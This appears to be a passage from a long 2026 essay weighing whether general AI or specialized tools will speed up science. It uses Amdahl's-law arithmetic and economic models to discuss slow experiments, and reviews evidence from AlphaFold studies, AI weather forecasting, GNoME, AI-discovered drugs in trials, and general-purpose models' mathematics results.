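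Javorsky also says that simulating one human body for a week would take the age of the universe, even with graphics chips covering the Earth. But useful predictions about the body may not require a full simulation. Simulating the forces between atoms was also impractical for most proteins, but AlphaFold predicted their shapes without doing it.

But AlphaFold had about 170,000 measured structures to learn from, and her complaint about medical data is harder to answer. Electronic health records exist largely to maximize billing. Up to 70 percent of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and 97 percent of the treatments that cure mice fail in people. An AI trained on this literature would also learn its mistakes.

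Money is another constraint. In 2020, researchers at MIT used a neural network to discover halicin, an antibiotic that patients still can't get. Javorsky blames the market, because antibiotics are unprofitable, but the published successes were in mice, so halicin might also have failed in people. The network was a specialized system, so the example is as awkward for critics of general AI as for its developers.

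Her historical evidence is weaker. She cites an estimate that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, and says this barely affected cancer mortality or the number of new drugs. But the age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. Growth in the number of papers is also a poor proxy for better thinking. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of her essay but thinks medicine also needs deeper AI.

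Javorsky's last point is that a trial can't reveal a drug's effect before the disease has run its course, just as more engineers can't speed up a pregnancy. The COVID-19 vaccines took only nine months, but COVID runs its course in two weeks, while chronic diseases take decades. Yet her own plan for reform includes shortening decade-long trials to a few years by finding early measurements that reliably predict how patients will fare later. She calls this the "highest-leverage technical problem in medicine", and a very intelligent AI might help to solve it. Someone would still have to check each measurement against patients whose outcomes are known, which is quick only if old trials kept the right samples.

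Emma Pierson, an AI professor whom Amodei mentored when she was a student, carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer. She has more reason than most people to hope he is right about a century of progress in a decade, but in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026), she says she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. Like Mukunda, she thinks AI does best where feedback is fast and plentiful. A chess program can produce unlimited data by playing itself, but cancer data are finite, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical.

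Pierson adds that scientists have yet to take full advantage of the AI they already have, and that AlphaFold, for example, has not yet revolutionized drug development. She also says that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it at first blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology because it feared that people would use it to make biological weapons. This made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. In this case, researchers were held back by the lack of a safe way to give them access to a model that already existed.

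### How one slow step limits the whole

Amodei accepts that experiments, data and regulation will slow AI down, so much of the disagreement is about how far. A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law helps with this. If a share *s* of the total time becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

The first term in the brackets is the time taken by the part that did not speed up, and the second is the time the faster part still takes. Gwern's remark about people who take up half the time corresponds to an *s* of 0.5 and an infinite *k*, which gives a speed-up of 2.

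Suppose a drug project takes ten years. A specialized tool that does 4 percent of the work instantly speeds up the project by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.04, which saves less than five months. A general system that makes half the work 20 times faster speeds it up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.025), or about 1.9, so the project takes five years and three months. These shares are illustrative, since the real ones differ from project to project.

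The general system does far better in this example, but its gain is nowhere near tenfold. A tenfold gain would require finishing in one year, so the steps that are not sped up could take at most 10 percent of the original time, and even then every other step would have to be instant. If they took 5 percent, the rest of the work would have to become 19 times faster.

### When better ideas mean fewer experiments

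The formula assumes that AI does not speed up the slow part, which developers have good reason to dispute. A better theory can make an experiment unnecessary, and better drugs need smaller trials, as Amodei argues. If the general system also halved the time needed for the slow half of the project, the speed-up would be 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.025), or 3.6, and the project would take two years and nine months. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the time for that half by 85 percent.

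Javorsky complains that a drug can greatly help 30 percent of patients and still fail its trial, because regulators look at the average result. If the drug does nothing for the other 70 percent, its average effect is 0.3 times its effect on the patients it helps, and detecting it takes roughly 11 times as many patients. A researcher who can identify the right 30 percent in advance needs a much smaller trial. Herceptin's developers did this without AI by testing the drug on women with HER2-positive tumors, but they still had to wait to see how long the women lived.

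Better design also makes a drug more likely to succeed in trials, which the formula leaves out because it measures only the time one project takes. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and better design raises this to three in ten, the same number of trials will produce three times as many medicines, though none of them would reach patients any sooner.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that AI needs rich data from human patients before it can design good drugs, and that trials are an important source of such data. Cutting trials too far could therefore make later drugs worse. The article also notes that researchers already have good ways to test osteoporosis drugs before human trials, but the cost of human trials still deters investors.

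In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Martin Borch Jensen, chief scientist of Gordian Biotechnology, says AI will get stuck on questions that need "data that we can't scale". For example, researchers still need living animals to learn how organs affect one another in a sick body. Better ideas could reduce the number of animals needed, but nobody knows by how much.

Critics of general AI can also use the developers' reply. If the specialized tool that does 4 percent of the work also gives researchers information that saves a tenth of the rest, the speed-up rises from 1.04 times to 1.16 times, and most of the benefit comes from time saved on work the tool doesn't do. An estimate of AlphaFold's value that counts only the time biologists used to spend finding structures is therefore too low.

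### What economists add

The economist Benjamin Jones works out a fuller version of this arithmetic in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his version, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

The last of these depends on how the tasks combine. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and AI makes one of them 100 times more productive. The ordinary average of 1 and 100 is 50.5. But if the project needs both tasks, the harmonic mean is a better guide, and it is only 2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/100), or 1.98. In Jones's model, the parameter θ (theta) sets the kind of average, where 1 gives the ordinary average and −1 gives the harmonic mean. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated θ for hundreds of fields of science and technology and got about −1 for the typical field.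 But that study compared the people in research teams, and machines might combine differently.

Jones also lets laboratories reallocate their spending, which the simple formula does not. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labor. If AI did everything that third pays for infinitely well, the simple formula would give a speed-up of 1.5. The laboratory would also no longer have to pay for that third, so it could spend 1.5 times as much on everything else, and progress would be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as fast. But much of that third goes on microscopes, buildings and chemicals. If AI can do only half of what it pays for, the speed-up falls to 1.44.

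Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks makes progress 4 times as fast, automating about half makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it 225 times as fast. Jones therefore concludes that Amodei's millions of AI geniuses wouldn't bring a tenfold acceleration if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer.

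This threshold is much easier to reach than the simple formula's 90 percent, because the model assumes that money can speed up the remaining work. That assumption is reasonable when the work is interviewing patients or running a machine, but much less reasonable when researchers are waiting to see whether patients survive for five years. For fields that involve a lot of waiting, the simple formula is probably the better guide.

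History somewhat supports Jones's pessimism about improving only some of the tasks. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), he says that the computing a dollar can buy has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in fifty years, while productivity across the economy has roughly tripled. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists don't seem to understand the economy ten times as fast. "Bottlenecks kill infinities," he says. These comparisons can't show how slow progress would have been without computers, but they make it hard to believe that a vast improvement in one input must produce a vast improvement in the result.

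He says much the same about AlphaFold. Drug designers who know a protein's shape still have many steps left, so he doesn't think AlphaFold makes discovering cancer drugs ten times as fast. He also notes that the most successful AI tools for discovery so far have been specialized, while language models cover far more subjects but make mistakes. A system that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a 50-step project without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. Language models therefore need reliable checks, which add another slow step if people do them.

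AI could still be important even if intelligence is not the main constraint. Jones calculates that people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as people today if economic growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, and about 15 times as rich if it stayed at 1.8 percent. The higher rate is 1.44 times the lower one, the same increase as in his cautious example. But Agrawal, McHale and Oettl write that economists are far from a consensus on how AI will affect growth.

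### Slow institutions

Even after a tool is finished, hospitals and companies have to adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took time to spread. They expect AI to take decades to spread, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

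One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in a real hospital it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals that have had this experience will rightly want to test the next tool carefully, which delays adoption. Epic's tool was specialized, so narrow systems face this delay too.

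By November 2026 the two had started a nonprofit with Rishi Bommasani to study these delays. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticizes AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. It points out that some of the industry's fiercest critics believe this too, and so concentrate on slowing AI down.

They are almost as impatient with people who say only that clinical trials take years. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests, and how regulators would have to change. Javorsky similarly proposes that regulators approve drugs sooner on certain conditions, demand stricter trials afterward, and quickly withdraw the drugs that fail.

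The formula shows why reform and AI each help more when combined. In the ten-year project, a reform that halved the slow half without any AI would give a speed-up of 1.33. The general system alone gives 1.9. If the two effects were independent, the combined speed-up would be 1.33 × 1.9, or about 2.5, but it is 3.6. As AI speeds up the other half, the slow half becomes almost all of the remaining time, so each month that regulators save shortens the project by a larger proportion. Javorsky contrasts the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute with the $540 billion that she expects investors to put into superintelligence in 2026. Her case for spending more on trials and data is strong, and it gets stronger if AI turns out to be as good as its developers hope.

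### What this means for general AI and specialized tools

In fields with slow experiments, general AI looks much less likely to deliver the promised century of progress in a decade. It would have to take over most of the work people do now or make most of the slow experiments unnecessary. It is still unclear how much open-ended research AI can take over. When Kapoor and colleagues asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

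The arithmetic also weakens developers' case for pursuing extreme intelligence. In the ten-year project, doing half the work 20 times faster makes the whole project 1.9 times faster, and doing that half instantly makes it twice as fast. A superintelligence that did the same tasks as an excellent system would therefore add very little. This supports Aguirre's position, which is to allow capable general tools and forbid superintelligence, unless only a superintelligence could think of the ideas that make experiments unnecessary. The developers' case is also much stronger in pure mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work and Jones expects that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously.

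Critics who claim that specialized tools bring large benefits need to be clearer about which benefits they mean. Someone can consistently call AlphaFold revolutionary for structural biology but only modestly useful for medicine. A medicine that comes from a specialized tool still needs trials, factories and someone willing to pay for it.

Many specialized tools together could do much more. Twelve perfect tools, each covering a different 4 percent of the work, would give a speed-up of 1.92, about the same as the general system. Each new tool would also save a larger share of the remaining time than the last, rising from 4 percent for the first to almost 8 percent for the thirteenth. Von Wendt's plan to build many narrow systems therefore looks better than AlphaFold's effect on medicine would suggest, if people can afford to build them all. The last few tasks might be the hardest to cover,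 because they are too varied or too poorly measured for a specialized system.

Slow steps also affect how much is lost by waiting for general AI. If a cure depends on a ten-year study of patients that doctors could start today, a one-year delay in AI needn't delay the cure, as long as the AI arrives before the study ends. But if nobody can design the study until the AI exists, every year of waiting delays the cure by a year.

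## What specialized systems have changed so far

Scientists have been able to download AlphaFold's predictions since July 2021, and several research groups have measured how much difference this made. Critics of general AI need that difference to be large for their argument to hold.

The number of predictions a system makes is a poor measure of what it has changed. Scientists would never have paid for most of AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures, so valuing them at the $100,000 cost of an experimental structure, or $20 trillion in total, overstates their worth. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, tracked 546,646 proteins from a database that favors biologically important ones and whose curators collect the main papers about each protein. Excluding papers about structure, only 14 percent of the proteins had at least one paper between 2017 and 2024.

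### More research on neglected proteins

Hill and Stein compare the roughly 8 percent of proteins that already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out with the 92 percent that did not. The predictions added little to what biologists knew about the first group, so if AlphaFold helps biologists, research on the second group should have grown faster.

Suppose papers on the solved proteins rose from 1,000 a year to 1,100, while papers on the unsolved ones rose from 500 to 660. The first group grew by 10 percent and the second by 32 percent, so the relative increase is 1.32 ÷ 1.10, or 20 percent. This method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold, which is reasonable because they grew at similar rates before 2021.

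The real relative increase averaged 16 to 25 percent, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins, and reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The average was 7 to 17 percent when they also counted a protein as solved if a fairly similar one had a known structure.

The biochemist Andrea Pauli's group knew that fertilization in zebrafish requires a protein called Bouncer on the surface of the egg, but not how Bouncer recognizes sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The predicted shape led the group to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and attach to Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea.

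The effect on biology as a whole is smaller than these percentages. Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one, so unsolved proteins accounted for only about 40 to 55 percent of the papers. A 20 percent increase for them would add 8 to 11 percent to the total, but only if researchers didn't shift work away from solved proteins, which the method can't rule out.

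The citations are also puzzling. If research on unsolved proteins was 35 percent higher in 2024 than it would otherwise have been, AlphaFold prompted about a quarter of those papers. Yet only about 2 percent of all the protein papers cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. The rate was about 50 percent higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, which suggests that AlphaFold is involved, but it must still have been under 3 percent. So around nine in ten of the papers that AlphaFold prompted would not have cited it. Hill and Stein think many users don't bother to, which is plausible for a biologist who just looks up a shape in a database. Still, nine in ten is a lot, and something else that changed around 2021 could explain part of the increase.

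### What laboratories did with the predictions

AlphaFold doesn't appear to have replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found no decline up to early 2024 in the number of structures laboratories sent to the Protein Data Bank, and leading journals kept publishing the results. The laboratories had collected the data for most of the latest structures after AlphaFold's release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

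Structural biologists have good reasons to keep experimenting, though some may simply be doing what they were trained to do. One comparison of about 100 proteins found that AlphaFold had misplaced roughly 10 percent of the amino acids with the highest confidence scores. Experiments can also show what shape a protein takes when attached to a particular drug.

AlphaFold has made many of these experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the protein's shape from the pattern of scattered rays. The pattern lacks some of the information they need, so they usually start from the known shape of a similar protein and adjust it to fit. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for proteins with one. By 2024 the gap was under 10 points,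 and in more than half of the reported cases without a similar structure, researchers started from an AlphaFold prediction.

In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) examined which proteins laboratories chose to study. They linked 530,495 proteins to the Protein Data Bank and calculated how much of each one AlphaFold had predicted with reasonable confidence. Almost every protein had a prediction, so they compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, before and after the predictions were released.

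Deposits of new structures rose by 41 percent for proteins that AlphaFold predicted completely, relative to proteins for which it predicted nothing usable. Follow-up deposits, on proteins that already had a structure, rose by 64 percent. Average coverage is 87 percent, so few proteins have coverage near zero. Comparing the best-covered quarter of proteins with the worst-covered quarter is a better guide to what happened to typical proteins, and there the differences are 14 percent for new structures and 21 percent for follow-up deposits.

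Mohnen and Gans estimate that the rate at which proteins had their first structure solved fell by 31 percent for proteins fully covered by AlphaFold, from only about 2 per 1,000 proteins a year. But they also found a fall when they ran the analysis as if AlphaFold had come out in 2016, so part of the decline began before AlphaFold existed.

These results can be consistent with Hill and Stein's because the two studies count different things. Hill and Stein count papers about what proteins do, and leave out papers that report structures. A biologist with a good prediction can start studying a protein's function without waiting for anyone to determine its structure. If a prediction is often good enough to replace the first experiment, we should expect more papers about proteins without solved structures, but no increase in first structures. Mohnen and Gans also checked publications and found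 a smaller increase than in deposits, closer to what other studies of publications have found.

The two studies also differ on the total number of deposits, which Hill and Stein found almost unchanged. The 41 percent figure compares proteins with one another, so it could rise if laboratories merely moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. It also depends on statistical adjustments, and the raw counts alone would not show a benefit from AlphaFold. In those counts, deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold predicts worst, because better electron microscopes had made many large proteins easier to study. Mohnen and Gans adjust for this.

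Their most worrying finding is that, for fully covered proteins, deposits showing a completely new type of fold fell by 62 percent, while deposits showing a new shape of a known protein rose by 41 percent. New shapes of known proteins are useful because AlphaFold 3 still struggles with proteins that change shape. But AlphaFold's successors will also need examples of unfamiliar kinds of proteins, and laboratories have less reason to provide them if a prediction already seems good enough. Anyone who wants to rely on specialized systems may have to pay for these experiments separately.

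### Are scientists exploring more?

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Before AlphaFold, the share of structure projects devoted to novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterward the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted with high confidence.

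Part of the disagreement may be about what "novel" means. Sun and colleagues group proteins whose sequences are at least 70 percent the same, and call a structure novel if its group had none before the preceding year. A protein that shares half its sequence with a solved one would count as novel. Mohnen and Gans measure how much a protein differs from its nearest solved relative, and find that the remaining first structures moved closer to familiar proteins. Laboratories could be choosing proteins that are novel by Sun and colleagues' definition but still fairly similar to solved ones. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Mohnen and Gans also find fewer first structures from whole groups of related proteins.

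Sun and colleagues' evidence is weaker on this point because they compare the results with a straight line that continues the earlier decline, and a decline in a share has to slow eventually. They also say they can't rule out other causes, such as laboratories reopening after the pandemic or the arrival of other AI tools.

Their results for biology outside the structure laboratories are more convincing because Hill and Stein also found a shift toward neglected proteins, using a different collection of papers. Papers that used structural knowledge shifted toward genes with no experimental structure, while other papers about genes did not. Among the papers that used structures, the share that discussed understudied human genes was 29 percent higher than expected from the earlier trend. However, both groups rely on comparisons around the same year.

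A fourth study, *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, compares researchers instead of proteins. It found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 percent more structures than other structural biologists, but published only 2.5 percent more papers, or 5.1 percent more for whole laboratories. Patents cited their work considerably more often, though only 100 patents cited papers that referred directly to AlphaFold 2.

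The main problem with this comparison is that scientists chose whether to use AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched users with non-users who were similar in publication record, field and other characteristics, but the users may still have been more inventive or better funded, since laboratories that adopt a new tool quickly are probably doing well already.

Sun and colleagues report that about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold. Even if AlphaFold caused the whole difference, so that those researchers produced 47 percent more than they otherwise would have, the total would be only about 7 percent higher than without it. Hill and Stein could easily have missed an increase of this size in figures that vary from quarter to quarter.

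### Weather forecasting

The evidence of benefits is much more direct in weather forecasting, because anyone can compare a forecast with the weather a few days later.

Conventional forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from about four decades of past weather instead. Given the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, it predicts the state six hours from now, then uses that prediction to make the next. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. In 2023 DeepMind reported that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based system on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

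That physics-based system belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services. In February 2025 the centre began running its own AI system every day alongside the older one. It reported that the AI system was up to 20 percent better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The centre is a credible judge because it has decades of experience measuring forecasts and had reason to favour its physics-based system.

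The benefits also reach people quickly, because a new forecast needs no clinical trial or factory and weather services already have ways to deliver it. In 2025 India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who can lose their seed if they plant before the rains have properly started. It is harder to measure how much money or how many lives such forecasts save, since that depends on how people use them.

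These systems still depend on conventional forecasting. A physics-based model helped produce the record of past weather that GraphCast was trained on, and similar methods turn the latest observations into its starting point. AI systems have also tended to underestimate the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. Critics of general AI can still use weather forecasting as their best example of a large benefit already achieved. But forecasting fits Hassabis's conditions for a suitable problem unusually well, so its success is little evidence of how AI would perform on problems with poor data.

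### GNoME and the trouble with counting predictions

GNoME, a DeepMind system for finding new crystals, was received less well. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson mention it alongside GraphCast as a model that other researchers can build on. DeepMind announced in 2023 that GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 that should be stable, and compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

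A crystal can break down into other compounds if their total energy is lower, so a crystal counts as "stable" here if no known combination of competing compounds has lower energy. GNoME estimates a proposed crystal's energy, and more exact calculations check the promising candidates. But these calculations apply at absolute zero, and they don't cover how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful.

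In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list of crystals predicted by DeepMind's GNoME and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for almost anyone to use. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. This is good evidence that the predictions can be right, but those laboratories didn't need GNoME to make the crystals.

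A related dispute shows how hard it is to confirm that a material is new. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, who drew on GNoME's data, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reexamined the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. One common error was to mistake a known material, in which two kinds of atoms are mixed at random, for a new one in which they alternate in a regular pattern.

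AlphaFold underwent a blind test before its developers released millions of predictions, and biologists could soon use individual predictions in their own experiments. GNoME had no comparable test of whether its crystals were new and useful. Some of its candidates may yet lead to better batteries or superconductors, but until somebody makes one and finds a use for it, critics of general AI shouldn't count GNoME among the large benefits.

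### Drugs in human trials

People most want these benefits in medicine, but specialized AI has had little effect on patients so far. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed as of October 2026.

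Trials have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in a larger group. The tracker gives the FDA's rough success rates as 70 percent, 33 percent and 25 to 30 percent. At those rates, about 6 or 7 percent of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in Phase 1 trials but may not keep this advantage in later phases. An AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, failed to get past an early trial. Even if every AI drug passed Phase 1, this would produce only 43 percent more medicines, while raising the Phase 2 success rate from 33 to 66 percent would double the number.

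This pattern makes sense if specialized AI is better at chemistry than at biology. It can help design a molecule that the body absorbs well and does little harm, which is what a drug needs to pass Phase 1. But even a well-designed molecule can fail in Phase 2 if its designers were wrong about the disease.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In a direct comparison with an existing drug, Sotyktu, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, against 14 percent for Sotyktu. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In earlier trials, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of about 30 percent of patients (AJMC, 2025).

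This would benefit patients, but AI was only partly responsible. The company that discovered zasocitinib used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and it chose a protein that researchers already knew was involved in the disease. The case shows that computers can help improve on an existing type of drug, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease.

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test of that idea because AI chose both the protein to target and the molecule. According to the anonymous website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 milliliters of lung capacity in a 12-week trial. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the trial had only 71 patients across all its groups. A trial with 320 patients and a year of treatment began in September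 2026.

AI can also help choose a treatment for each patient. Moderna and Merck use it to select targets in a person's tumor for a personalized vaccine, given with an existing cancer drug. The companies announced that their Phase 3 trial met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning or spreading. This may be the best clinical result so far for a treatment that relies on specialized AI. But the trial tested the vaccine as a whole, so it can't show how much worse patients would have done if people or simpler software had chosen the targets.

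### Whether enough time has passed

Most of these drugs cannot be used to judge AlphaFold, because work on them started too early. Zasocitinib's design, for example, dates to about 2016. Drugs from Isomorphic Labs would be a fairer test, but as of November 2026 the company had not given any of them to a person.

Hill and Stein looked for an earlier sign that AlphaFold was opening up new possibilities for medicine. Before testing a drug in people, researchers run experiments to find small molecules that stick to the right protein. If AlphaFold were having this effect, these experiments should be shifting toward proteins whose shapes it revealed. They found no shift by 2024, but their estimate is imprecise because only 1 percent of the proteins have any such experiments on record and drug companies keep many of theirs secret.

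A shortage of suitable proteins is unlikely to be the reason. Scientists think drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them. Hill and Stein suggest that companies need to know what a protein does in a disease before they will invest in it, and they can't learn that from its shape alone. The number of studies on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease began to rise around 2023 and had grown substantially by 2024.

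The lack of approved drugs is almost no evidence against AlphaFold, because a new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients. A drug that began with an AlphaFold structure released in July 2021 would arrive between 2031 and 2036. Saquinavir, an early HIV drug, took only six years because regulators hurried during an emergency, and even at that pace the drug would arrive in 2027.

It is stronger evidence against the companies that promised to shorten these timelines, but the numbers are still small. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts 117 AI-assisted drugs that had entered human trials by July 2025. At the usual success rates, seven or eight would eventually get through all three phases, and many haven't had time to finish.

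Five years has been enough to show that AlphaFold helps biologists, and less than two years of daily use was enough to show that AI improves weather forecasts. In medicine, critics of general AI and developers who say that slowing AI down would delay lifesaving drugs are both still relying on predictions. Primack and Rychlewski point out that the developers' claim needs to be supported by results rather than rhetoric.

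## What general-purpose models have proved in mathematics

In mathematics, developers of general-purpose models have results as well as predictions. In 2026, these models settled several of the field's most famous problems, sometimes with expert help. This is the developers' strongest evidence, and it comes from a field where specialized systems were still ahead in 2024.

### From silver to gold

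The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for high school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on that year's problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved three of the others. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. That score would have earned a silver medal.

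AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned by attempting a huge number of problems and receiving a reward whenever Lean accepted a proof. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model, which suggests extra points or lines to draw, with a program that works out what follows from them. People first had to translate the contest problems into formal language, and AlphaProof spent up to three days on some of them, while the student contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

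At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points, exactly enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits.

This is nearly a direct comparison, but the problems were different and the seven-point gap equals one problem. The general-purpose models were also a year newer, and Google had given Gemini extra training in mathematics and a collection of good solutions. DeepMind might have reached gold with another year of work on AlphaProof. Still, the general-purpose models scored higher in less time and without a translator.

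They were soon applied to unsolved problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a chatbot had settled the "unit distance" conjecture, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can be exactly the same distance apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, this took only a straightforward query. OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model it was releasing to the public, to prove a network conjecture that had been open for more than fifty years. Scientific American reports that people only had to tell the model not to give up.

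### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer, though irregularly, as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the formula overestimates this by 3,104. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about a related function. If it is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for ten billion is 100,000.

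Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, after working on it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he found where to apply them in the real problem. Claude then began to suggest steps that astonished him, and near the end it "far outpaced" him. His timeline covers about six weeks and begins with a related result from OpenAI.

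Konstantin Kakaes, in his Quanta Magazine column *Transformation*, judges that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert can do with a general-purpose model than of what the model can do alone.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that it took only a day to check. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland,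 2026) lists many such checks. Sutherland used Claude, a general-purpose model, to help run them, but the results came from the checkers.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary form. One expert told Kakaes that Alpöge's outline reads as if "an insane person" wrote it, and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. Five days later, a 76,000-line Lean version appeared, less than half a percent of the original's length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that it works too.

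AI may not have been the only way to reach a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI, although he says it has problems and is far from ready. If he can fix it, Claude will have saved mathematicians some years of waiting, but it won't have done something people couldn't do.

### Two results about hard problems

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a host has a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away", and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all. With 100 possible guests there are 2^100 guest lists, far too many to try. Researchers had found faster methods, but their guaranteed worst-case running time still grew by a fixed factor with every extra guest. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this.

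On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a method that does avoid it, with a Lean proof. Anthropic published another, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that people understood these results quickly.

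The Unique Games Conjecture is the claim that a certain labeling puzzle is very hard to solve even approximately. It matters because of what it implies about other problems. Suppose a city wants a camera on at least one end of every street and wants to buy as few as possible. Nobody knows a fast way to find the minimum, but it is easy to use at most twice as many as necessary. The city picks a street with no camera, puts one at each end, and repeats until every street is covered. None of the streets it picks share a junction, so even the best plan needs a separate camera for each.

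If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee even a slightly better result, such as 1.99 times the minimum, unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, which hardly any experts believe. The conjecture would also imply similar limits for many other problems.

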